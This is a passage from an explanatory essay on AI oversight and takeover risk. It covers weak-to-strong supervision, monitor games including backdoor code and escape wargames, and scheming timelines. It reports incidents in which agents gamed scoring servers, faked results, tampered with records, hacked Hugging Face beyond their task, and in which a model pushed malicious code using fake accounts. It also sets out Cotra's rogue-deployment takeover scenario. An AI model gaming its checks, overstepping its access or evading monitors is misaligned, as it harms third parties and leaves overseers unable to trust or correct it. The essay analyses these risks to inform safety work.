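| Work with a known answer or automatic test | FrontierMath problems, code with tests | A program | When the model finds a way to pass without doing the task |
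| Work an expert can check at a glance | A simple chart | A quick look | When there is more work than reviewers can look at |
| Work an expert can check slowly | A pilot experiment, a large software rewrite | Hours of inspection | Already, in some cases, if training relies on quick reviews |
| Work on which experts disagree | Choosing a research strategy | Nothing reliable | Possibly before the model reaches human level |

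Many real jobs span several rows. A research project includes code with tests, an experiment that takes hours to inspect, and a choice of research question, which experts may disagree about. A good signal for the code does little to improve the choice of question.

To measure where a task stands, developers could take, say, 200 pieces of a model's work that quick reviewers have already accepted or rejected, and have experts judge each one with as much time as they need. This gives estimates of *a* and *b*. If the experts judge 100 of the pieces to be bad and the quick reviewers had accepted 85 of those, *b* is 85%, give or take about 7 points. Repeating the measurement with each new model would show whether *b* is rising. If careful experts still disagree with one another, this method doesn't work, and the task belongs in the last row.

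### How much a weak supervisor can teach

Scalable oversight is meant to extend the range of AI work that people can judge. One question is whether a supervisor can get good work from a model that is better than the supervisor at the task. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studied this using two models, because nobody could yet test people supervising a superhuman AI. A small, weak model took the place of the people and labelled the training examples, and a larger, stronger model learned from those labels.

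The student could in principle do better than its teacher, because it may already have learned most of what the task requires during pretraining. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which ability to use, and they can do that even if many are wrong.

Researchers report the result as PGR, the share of the gap between teacher and student that weak supervision closes. They measure the student's full ability by training it on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 64% of cases right and the student could get 84%. If weak supervision brings the student to 68.6%, the PGR is 4.6 ÷ 20, or 0.23, and at 83.4% it would be 0.97. A student that ends at 62%, below its teacher, has a PGR of −0.1. PGR is unreliable when the gap is small. With a gap of two points, random variation of half a point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.25.

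In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents look for better methods. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. On the main dataset, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague research direction, and they shared their findings and code. Without different starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

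One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, shows where the improvement comes from. It first has the untrained student judge which reply in each pair is better, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example, and combines the two judgements with Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher picks reply A and is right 70% of the time on such examples, whichever reply is better, while the student gives A only a 20% chance of being better. The combined probability for A is 0.7 × 0.2 ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 37%, so the method favours B despite the teacher's choice. It then trains the student on the revised labels and repeats the process.

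This works if the strong model's own answers are informative, but it gives the supervisor no independent way to find out when they are wrong. If a model were confidently mistaken, or had learned to give misleading answers, the same procedure could replace the supervisor's correct judgment with the model's wrong one.

The method also did not transfer to a production model. Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the best version gained half a point, which was within the noise. The model's judgments on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they asked for those judgments too simply, as a single choice between A and B, so this one early failure may not reflect a fundamental limit.

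The agents' methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. Their best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still about twice the human baseline. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where the student's own judgments were less accurate.

The agents also cheated. On the mathematics data, one noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the student to choose it. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made the teacher unnecessary. Some extracted the hidden answers from the scoring server by changing the prediction for a single test case, resubmitting everything and checking whether the PGR rose or fell. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict.

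None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but they detected them and disqualified the entries. The results remain impressive, but both the score and the final check depended on correct labels that the researchers held back. The same is true of the benchmarked failures that Chen and colleagues' agents corrected. A task without correct labels would have no PGR to improve. Anthropic hopes that a weak-to-strong method that works across many checkable tasks could train models on fuzzier ones, where nobody can compute a score. The failure on Sonnet 4 is a reason to doubt that present methods are general enough.

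### AI reviewers and their shared mistakes

People can also have one AI system review another's work. Greenblatt found that this helped, but less than one might hope. Reviewers sometimes believed a misleading write-up, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. They missed more cheating when he hadn't told them what to look for. When the model doing the work launched its own reviewer, it sometimes wrote instructions that led to a more lenient review. Reviewers' ratings were also sometimes a poor measure of progress, because runs that cheated could look better than honest runs that achieved more.

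Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If five reviewers each miss a fault 30% of the time, independently, all five will miss it about 0.2% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five may miss it 30% of the time. A commenter on Leike's essay raised this as an objection to automated alignment research. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make separate errors and criticise each other. A field that relies on one model, or a few closely related ones, could lose that protection.

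*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which models favoured their own judgements, and those of other models in the same family, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In Hong's November test, models also preferred their own output to better work by people. Reviewers from a different company's model family should help, but companies that use similar training data and grading methods may produce models with similar blind spots.

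### Supervising in steps

The weak-to-strong experiments assume a student that isn't trying to deceive its teacher. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the harder case, with games in which a strong model tries to get something past a weaker supervisor. They used four:

- In Mafia, one player secretly eliminates the others, who try to work out who it is.
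- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who is right.
- In Backdoor Code, a model hides harmful behaviour in a program and the supervisor tries to spot it.
- In Wargames, a model in a simulated AI company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it.

Engels and colleagues rated each model with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A player with score G beats one with score H with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)), so a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Each model had a general score, from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate scores in each game for supervising and for evading supervision. The researchers then estimated how the game scores rise with general ability.

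The results differed between games. In Mafia, extra ability helped the supervisors more than the deceiver. On most of the Debate datasets, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters gained no advantage. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models.

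Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate the chance of successfully supervising a model 400 general points stronger, with the best number of steps. It was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is little better than guessing, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The chances generally fell further as the gap grew.

Supervising in steps means that a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the target is 800 general points above the first supervisor, and that in this game a supervisor has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. If game scores rise point for point with general ability, the formula gives:

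| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each added step is another chance to fail. If the supervisor had no advantage over an equally able opponent, using a single step would be best, and it would succeed only about 1% of the time. Dividing the problem into steps therefore can't make up for a bad method of supervision. The method has to give the supervisor an advantage at equal ability, preferably one that grows as both sides improve.

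These figures aren't reliable forecasts for real systems. The models deceived because they were prompted to, and most of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although a supervisor corrupted at one step could pass the fault to the next. Real debaters might also cooperate to fool the judge. Still, the Debate result modestly supports the method Buhl and colleagues used as the basis for their safety sketch.

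Engels and colleagues also consider oversight that has to succeed repeatedly, where any failure means a permanent loss of control. If each round has a 10% chance of failure, the chance of still being in control falls below half after about 6.6 rounds. That takes about 26 months if a new model needs supervising every four months, and less than seven months if one needs it every month.

How well supervision in steps works depends on whether takeoff is continuous and how fast it is. Four steps require three intermediate models, evenly spaced in ability. If AI jumped straight to the target, only one step would be possible, and the chance of success in the example would fall from 33% to 9%. A fast but continuous takeoff would supply the intermediate models but leave little time to align each one. Four steps take 16 months at four months each. A developer in a hurry could use only the middle intermediate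 model, which would save eight months but lower the chance of success to 25%.

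## Find where a single failure could be irreversible

Occasional failures of supervision are tolerable if they can be repaired. The fifth estimate is the level of ability and access at which people might not be able to repair the damage. Better models bring that level closer, but so do wider access, longer unsupervised work, more copies and higher speed, even if the model is no more intelligent.

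### What makes one failure larger

The damage a model can do depends on its access, how long it works before anyone checks, and how many copies run at once. Copies share the same faults, so a situation that leads one to do something harmful may well lead hundreds to do it.

A rough estimate of the damage is:

harm before anyone intervenes = copies affected × actions per hour × hours until someone stops them × harm per action

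An agent that takes 60 actions an hour can take 60 harmful actions between checks if a person checks it every hour. If 500 copies run at the same rate and someone checks them once a day, they can take 720,000. Christiano's ρ is a limit on the harm from a single decision, so anyone estimating it also has to consider how many decisions one fault can affect before people react.

Even a large harm can be reversible. A company can recover from a week without its website, but it can't take back stolen medical records. The extreme case is a failure that leaves people unable to correct later ones, for instance because they lose control of the training process.

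A single failure can become irreversible well before people lose the ability to judge an AI's work. If an AI deletes an archive, anyone who reads the log can see what went wrong, even if the archive can't be recovered. By July 2026, AI agents had attacked real people and organisations during tests. In November 2026, Epoch AI's staff could still find the faults in the best models' research and office work.

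### Seven hundred agents against one company

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 of them came to work together.

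Some tasks were impossible because the weakness didn't allow the required break-in. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them started a message board on a system they shared. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July it held over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task. That would have been enough to pass, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also read their records and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. So they tried to fool the scorer, alter their records and learn how the scorer worked. They ended up looking for clues on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

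Early on 11 July, one of OpenAI's agents found a way to extract data from Hugging Face. Hundreds of others abandoned what they were doing to join in, and by the afternoon they were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Many of the runs ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

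If all 700 agents had worked for 24 hours, they would have put in 16,800 hours, more than eight years of full-time work for one person. The true figure is probably lower because some joined late, but a weekly review of the agents' work could still have missed the whole attack.

The group could also do things that no single member could. Some agents risked ruining their own task to run experiments that the others could learn from. A lone agent has no use for such an experiment, so a developer who tests one copy at a time may underestimate what many copies can do.

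Wijk and colleagues found results faked by an agent in about 7% of the records they examined. The fakes they found were small, obvious trials, but the researchers couldn't rule out better ones. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, although agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after that, and it didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

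OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal prototype that the company didn't intend to release. An estimate of possible harm therefore has to start from when a model first gets access to tools, which may be months before launch.

### An attack on a real software project

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a task to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and had switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its generally available models. In nine of 43 runs, the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

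In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's security monitoring raised an alarm on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all related tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the attack did no real-world harm.

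Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm anyone.

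After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After sixteen, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. This result depends somewhat on the question's wording. When asked more simply whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

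Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 considered the question, it often reasoned badly. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding tool, although human programmers use such tools too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect *motivated reasoning*, in which the model arrives at whatever conclusion lets it continue. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might accept the same invalid arguments.

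People had no trouble judging this attack, and the model usually judged it correctly when asked. The hard part was making sure the model acted on that judgment during a long task involving a real person.

### Did oversight fail or work?

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, gives the more alarming reading. Writing in a personal capacity after the investigation, she says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier. She thinks that within six months (by about the end of February 2027), leading agents will probably be able to set up a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without permission.

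In her scenario, the group recruits newer models and weakens the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to AI, until the group controls how the next models develop. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those models. People could lose the ability to correct the problem long before outsiders saw anything that looked like a takeover.

Cotra's 50% is an impression, and nobody has a way to measure it. Her scenario also requires agents to hide from people for a long time, whereas the July agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program. She replies that they could easily have hidden better if they had been concerned about human investigators, so she thinks the next warning may be harder to see.

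The more hopeful reading is that people noticed both failures, stopped them and learned from them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the Claude incidents of that summer to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also describes changes the company made within a month. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked when tested in a re-creation of the attack scenario.

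Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models may be better trained, or they may more often recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment, and that models that suspected this generally didn't attack. They think this may explain part of the improvement. They also left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it was too aware of being in a simulation. The improvement is therefore only modest evidence that correction works.

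Restricting access is a more dependable fix, because a model with no internet connection can't attack a stranger's project, whatever it thinks about the test. But the restriction has to actually be in place. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which Claude was told during an outside partner's test that it had no internet access, when a configuration mistake had left it connected. In a search for similar cases, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged and found no others as severe.

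Both readings fit what happened. Correction could begin in July because the failures hadn't removed anyone's ability to respond. But the agents at OpenAI were active for days before Hugging Face shut them out. If the agents had had access to something nobody could restore, that response might have come too late.

### Better behaviour and higher stakes

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, March 2026) that risk can grow even as models behave better every year. More capable models are also more aligned on several measures, he writes, but the improvement is too small to match the higher stakes. His graphs illustrate intuitions and contain no data.

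Suppose the rate of serious failures halves every year while the harm from each one doubles every six months. After three years, failures are one-eighth as frequent but 64 times as harmful, so expected harm has risen eightfold. Claude's false reports about its coding work fell by two-thirds, which is a real improvement in the failure rate. But if the harm from a typical false report quadrupled over the same period, the expected harm per episode still rose.

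Heavier use has a similar effect. If one run in a million ends in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100,000 runs is about 10%. If developers make the model ten times safer and customers then run it ten million times, the chance is 63%.

Barak's most important good news was that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use some models to monitor others. The Hugging Face attack makes this less reassuring, because 1,200 agents cooperated in ways that nobody had approved. But those agents were doing the tasks, so their cooperation doesn't show that a model assigned to monitor them would have joined in. Barak had already called for more work on monitoring and aligning systems with vast numbers of agents.

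### When AIs would want to take over, and when they could

The July agents did serious damage without any apparent plan to seize power. A model with such a plan would be much more dangerous. The danger depends on the capability level at which AIs trained with current methods start wanting to take over, and the level at which they could succeed. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, drew this distinction in a 2025 online discussion with Yudkowsky, who had compared AI to a dragon that becomes strong enough to burn down its owners' city.

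Shlegeris saw no strong reason for the two levels to be close together, especially if developers work to prevent a takeover. Individual people, for example, are often clever enough to plot against others but hardly ever clever enough to overpower humanity.

If the wish comes much earlier than the ability, researchers can study it in systems too weak to act on it successfully. They can correct this most dangerous fault by ordinary trial and error, trying a new training method, checking whether the plotting stops, and trying again if it doesn't. Weak systems are also relatively bad at hiding their intentions.

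If AIs develop a wish to take over long after they become able to, there is a period when they are better than people at almost everything but aren't trying to take over. People can then use them to work on alignment and to guard against later systems. Shlegeris noted that such AIs might for some reason be useless for this work despite their ability. The overselling that Greenblatt describes is one way this could happen. A system powerful enough to take over can also cause irreversible harm by accident.

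| Order of the two levels | What people can do in the gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting comes much earlier | Study plotting and test fixes in weak systems | The fixes may not work on strong systems |
| Wanting comes much later | Use capable, well-intentioned AIs for alignment research | Their work may be poor in ways people can't see, and accidents remain possible |
| Both come at about the same time | Very little | The first serious attempt might succeed |

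Shlegeris called these arguments plausible but not very robust. Another participant in the discussion objected that the first case helps only if the wish comes *far* earlier. If the gap is small, the weak systems may already be good at hiding what they want, and if it is large, they may differ too much from the strong systems for the lessons to carry over.

Fast progress shortens the time between the two levels in either case. Nobody knows where the levels lie, but suppose they are 14 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, people would have a year, enough for three corrections of four months each. At four times that pace, they would have three months, too short for even one. Even continuous progress doesn't help if AI crosses the whole range in a few weeks.

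People can move the levels to some extent. An AI can take over with less ability if it already administers a company's computers and trains its successors, so giving it more access lowers the second level. Isolation and monitoring raise it. Changes in training could raise or lower the first level.

### Estimates of when scheming will appear

In the same 2025 discussion, Greenblatt gave about a 60% chance that, in the vast majority of contexts, AIs won't scheme until somewhat after they surpass top human experts at nearly everything. That leaves about a 40% chance that scheming starts earlier.

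A good outcome requires more than scheming starting late. People also need a fair amount of time with AIs at roughly that level, and they have to get decent research out of them and then hand over alignment work successfully. Greenblatt put the chance of all this, including the late start, at about 35%. His estimates imply only about a 58% chance that the rest goes well if scheming does start late. He added that weaker versions of these conditions could also turn out well with more effort.

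In his April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that when AI fully automates AI research, the largest problem will probably be sloppy work that looks good. One reason he gave is that models still do much of their reasoning in readable text and have no large shared memory that people can't read. He thought developers would likely change at least one of these before full automation, and if they do, he would be much more worried about scheming at that point. At much higher levels of capability, he would be very worried about scheming whatever the design.

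AISI's later finding that models are becoming harder to monitor fits Greenblatt's fear, although it isn't evidence that models have started scheming.

Scheming may also begin without anyone seeing it. Greenblatt suggests that an AI can wait if it expects later models to share its goals, because they may get a better chance. If it expects developers to replace it with a model that has different goals, it has a reason to act early, and people are then more likely to catch it. A long period without incidents could therefore mean either that the AIs aren't scheming or that they are waiting. In Greenblatt's view, people can rule out waiting only if they are confident that the AIs aren't yet capable of scheming undetected. People most need that confidence about more capable models, but it is also harder to have about them.

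### From a bad training signal to a takeover

A model could attempt a takeover even if it isn't scheming. If a faulty training signal led it to learn merely to look successful, it might eventually use force to protect that appearance, with catastrophic results.

Ajeya Cotra described such a scenario in her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. In her scenario, AIs trained on human feedback learn to pursue measured quality instead of actual quality. They eventually seize control of whatever determines their reward and defend it against people. An appendix to Greenblatt's essay, written mostly by Alex Mallen, explains how training might lead to this outcome.

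The scenario starts with raters rewarding work that only looks good, as they already do on some hard-to-check tasks. Customers complain, so the company begins training its models on real work, where results take longer to arrive. A trick discovered after a week now earns a penalty, but one that nobody ever discovers still earns a reward. The model learns to make its work look good over longer and longer periods. It is in much the same position as Christiano's employee, whose manager kept lengthening the performance review.

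Greater ability can give a model a reason to attack the people and systems that check it, even if its goal stays the same. Suppose honest work on a difficult task earns a reward 60% of the time, while faked results earn it 50% of the time because an audit catches half of them. The model could also try to disable the audit before submitting a fake, but it gets no reward if that attempt fails. If the attempt would succeed only 10% of the time, honest work is still the best way to earn the reward, but at 90%, disabling the audit is.

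The Hugging Face attack resembles the early part of this route. Agents that couldn't do their tasks looked for ways to appear to have done them, which led them to tamper with records and break into another company. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents always said they tampered to trick the automated scorer. A model with the goal of lasting control over the people who judge it would be much further along this route.

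Efforts to correct the signal could therefore make a catastrophe more likely. Training on real work may well fix the overselling that customers notice, but it also gives the model practice at pursuing rewards over long periods in the real world. One possible remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell a model during training that a certain trick is allowed, in the hope that it won't learn to cheat where cheating is forbidden. This instruction is harder to add when the training data come from customers' tasks, because developers often can't rerun those tasks with different instructions.

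The bad signal can also lead to scheming. Training may keep rewarding cheating while the company rejects any model that cheats visibly in use. A model can pass both filters if it cheats in training and behaves well elsewhere. Schemers fit this pattern because cheating in training protects their goals and behaving well afterwards wins them trust. Greenblatt points out that other kinds of model fit it too, so passing both filters doesn't prove that a model is scheming.

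He also doesn't see today's overselling as part of a plan of sabotage, and the habits that produce it may never turn into a single long-term aim. The appendix also says that AIs that want only to look successful might report one another if training rewarded them for it, which would give people plenty of warning. But it adds that the warnings might not be enough, because people could recognize the danger and still not know how to resolve it.

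## Check whether a fix that works on weaker systems holds on stronger ones

Anthropic's extra training data reduced blackmail by Claude models to almost nothing, and the improvement persisted in the next model. None of those models could have taken control from people, however badly they behaved. The last of the six estimates is the chance that a fix developed on such models still works on a system that could take control. Slow progress allows more corrections, but they help at the first critical try only if their lessons carry over to the stronger system.

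### A dragon that grows slowly

*The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to AI as an extinction threat, claims that many of the alignment problems of superhuman AI don't naturally appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. It concludes that people will have to solve these problems on the first critical try. One participant in the online discussion of *The Problem* objected that this conclusion doesn't follow if progress is slow.

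Yudkowsky answered by comparing AI to a dragon in a city. While the dragon is small, its owner can learn from every mistake. Once it can defeat the army and burn the city, the owner has to rely on methods nobody has tested on a dragon that strong. Yudkowsky thinks it makes no difference whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, or whether a hundred owners raise one each, because people would still be relying on evidence they gathered before mistakes became unsurvivable.

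Yudkowsky illustrated this with invented numbers. In his example, 24 things change between the systems whose failures people survive and the systems whose failures kill them. Twelve of the changes appear early in a milder form, and people notice them. People foresee another six and deliberately produce them in the laboratory. The remaining six surprise everyone and cause a third of the previously tested solutions to fail, which is enough to kill everyone.

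The changes he had in mind include AIs becoming smarter than any one person and then smarter than humanity, each generation of AIs writing the next, and AIs gaining options they never had during training. He considered the example generous because he doubted that even two-thirds of the solutions would survive, or that companies would look for problems so carefully and wait until they had fixed them. He pointed out that Claude Sonnet was already deleting tests it couldn't pass, and that nobody had halted AI development over it.

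### What the critics accept and what they dispute

Few of Yudkowsky's serious critics deny that there is a first critical try. In 2022 Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on that try, but accused Yudkowsky of wrongly concluding from this that people can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also counts the first critical try among the core difficulties. The dispute is over how much of what people learn beforehand will still apply when that try comes.

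Shlegeris thought that much of what developers learn from weaker systems could apply to stronger ones. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, although the two places differ, so anyone who doubts that a safety measure will carry over has to name a difference that would break it. He worried most about an AI working against its developers, because it would hide a fault until the fault could do the most harm. He wanted developers to become confident, before their AIs were able to take over, that those AIs weren't working against them.

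He also saw no reason to expect two dozen changes at the critical point, since machine learning doesn't normally produce many massive discontinuities. Another participant expected the changes to come mostly one at a time if progress is gradual. One exception might be a revolt that every AI joins at about the same moment, because joining becomes worthwhile for each once the others join. But when Yudkowsky asked Shlegeris whether he expected only one thing to be breaking at any given time, Shlegeris said he definitely didn't.

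Yudkowsky's numbers can be used to estimate how much gradual progress would help. Suppose the six surprises are spread evenly over eight generations of AI, and only the last generation is dangerous. People can then survive most of the surprises and repair the damage, and on average only 0.75 of a surprise comes with the dangerous generation. If a given solution has a 67% chance of surviving six surprises, and each surprise does equal damage, it has about a 95% chance of surviving 0.75 of a surprise.

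However, some changes can't be spread out in this way. An AI either has a real opportunity to take over or it doesn't, and researchers can't learn from earlier generations how AIs behave when they have one.

### Does every solution have to hold?

A commenter objected to the end of Yudkowsky's example, arguing that if two-thirds of the solutions survive, that should be plenty, because a good plan has many safeguards that fail for different reasons. The commenter imagined several monitors reading an AI's thoughts, with people ready to shut the AI down if any monitor raises an alarm. A malicious AI would then have to get past every monitor.

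The chance that a set of solutions succeeds depends heavily on how many of them have to hold. Suppose there are six solutions, each with an independent two-thirds chance of surviving the surprises. If all six have to hold, the chance of success is (2/3)^6, or about 9%. If one is enough, the chance is 1 − (1/3)^6, or about 99.9%.

Correlation narrows this range. In the middle column below, there is a 20% chance that a single surprise defeats all six solutions at once. Otherwise, each solution has an independent one-in-six chance of failing, so its total chance of failure is still one third.

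| | Failures independent | 20% chance that all fail together | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six must hold | 9% | 27% | 67% |
| At least four must hold | 68% | 75% | 67% |
| One is enough | 99.9% | 80% | 67% |

If there is a 20% chance that all the monitors fail together, adding more monitors cannot raise the chance of success above 80%. Correlation helps most when every solution has to hold, because correlated failures tend to occur in the same cases. When four of the six must hold, a little correlation helps slightly, and when only one must hold, correlation lowers the chance of success.

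Yudkowsky and the commenter were probably imagining different things. Six surprises might create six separate problems, each of which would need its own working solution. For example, a monitor for deceptive thoughts does nothing about an AI that sincerely misunderstands its instructions. If each of the six problems has two independent safeguards, each with a two-thirds chance of holding, the plan succeeds about 49% of the time. With three safeguards per problem, it succeeds about 80% of the time.

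Safeguards are hard to make independent when the AI is hostile, because it can wait until all of them happen to be weak at the same time. Monitors built from related models may also share blind spots, as AI reviewers do. An alarm is useful only if people act on it, which was Yudkowsky's point about the deleted tests.

### A satellite that knows when it is in orbit

Another participant restated Yudkowsky's argument in terms of engineering tests. A car maker can crash a few cars and trust the results, because the cars it sells are almost exact copies of the ones it tested and real crashes resemble the test closely enough. Satellites are harder to test because engineers can put each component in a vacuum chamber but can't remove gravity, and a part might break only after two years in space. Many satellites fail, though many others work on the first try.

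An AI is harder still, because it may be able to tell whether an opportunity to take over is real. The participant compared this to a satellite with a switch between "Test mode" and "Launch mode", which run significantly different code. The engineers can test only in the first mode but must launch in the second. Even if they remove every fault they find, they still may not know what will happen after launch.

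One answer is to build *honeypots*, fake opportunities that the AI can't tell from real ones. The participant thought developers probably couldn't do this for a superhuman AI. Someone replied that developers can use honeypots on weaker AIs to improve their alignment methods, but this again raises the question of whether the improvements carry over to stronger ones.

The value of a clean test record depends mostly on whether the AI recognises the tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would seize a real opportunity to misbehave. If such a model would fall for each honeypot half the time, independently, ten clean results reduce that chance to about 0.02%. If it would recognise and avoid every honeypot, even ten thousand clean results leave the chance at 20%. Current models seem to fall between these cases. For instance, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less, but still cheated, after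 being told that it was in a benchmark.

In another discussion, an alignment researcher argued that there will be no single decisive day, because developers keep releasing slightly more capable models into slightly wider use. A growing tendency to act covertly should therefore show up in real incidents long before any extinction. Greenblatt broadly agreed that people could probably study scheming in advance, but he described a case in which this goes badly. Suppose AIs can reliably hide their scheming above one level of ability but can take over only at a much higher one. Researchers could then study only schemers below the first level, but their methods would have to work up to the second.

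The schemers that researchers catch may also be unrepresentative, because they were bad at hiding. Greenblatt called this case relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. Researchers might address this by creating schemers whose goals conflict with those of other AIs, which gives them a reason to take risks or accept deals instead of waiting.

### Failures that extra time doesn't cure

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a broader argument in his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. If ordinary trial and error can align AI, he reasoned, people will probably survive anyway, so alignment researchers should mostly concentrate on the cases where it can't. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later essay that questions his confidence, lists five ways he thinks trial and error can fail:

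- A sudden jump in ability leaves no time for a second attempt.
- The AI behaves well in order to deceive people.
- Training hides problems instead of removing them.
- People don't know what to look for.
- People get what they measure, which differs from what they want.

Only the sudden jump is directly about speed. A commenter on Wentworth's essay suggested replacing "fast takeoff" in the list with "irreversible catastrophe", because the real problem is the limited number of attempts. That number is zero in an extremely fast takeoff and larger in a slow one, but both have a deadline. Wentworth agreed. The commenter added that the problem keeps changing as AIs improve, so even in a slow takeoff people don't get repeated attempts at the same problem.

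Wentworth's main complaint about RLHF is that it hides problems. When raters punish the faults they see, a model can get better ratings by having fewer faults or by making them harder to see. Suppose a model has one visible fault, and each round of retraining has a 30% chance of removing it, a 10% chance of hiding it and a 60% chance of leaving it visible. If developers retrain every such model until they see nothing wrong, 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 25%, of the finished models will have a hidden fault. More time lets the developers finish retraining, but it doesn't change this share.

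This matters for a strategy that Anthropic calls Bumpers, in which developers look for warning signs of misalignment and go back to an earlier stage of training if they find any. Anthropic hypothesizes, but says it isn't certain, that a fairly small number of rounds will probably produce a model without warning signs, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. In the example above, the first part of the hypothesis is true and the second is doubtful.

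Developers can improve the odds by reserving some tests that they never use to guide retraining. If such a test catches half of the models with hidden faults, and developers reject those models, the share of faulty models among the rest falls from 25% to about 14%. If they retrain against that test too, it gradually loses its value.

Wentworth imagined a case in which people fail to look for the right thing. Someone asks an AI to design a fusion generator, and the design works, but nobody asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Readers suggested that the AI could tell people which questions to ask. Wentworth replied that people couldn't verify its answers, and that acting on malicious advice just once could end the process of trial and error.

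Getting what you measure is a particular problem when people want to understand something. If they judge an AI's explanations by whether they feel they understand, they reward persuasion as well as real explanation. The same thing happens in Christiano's story of investors who believe their money has achieved something.

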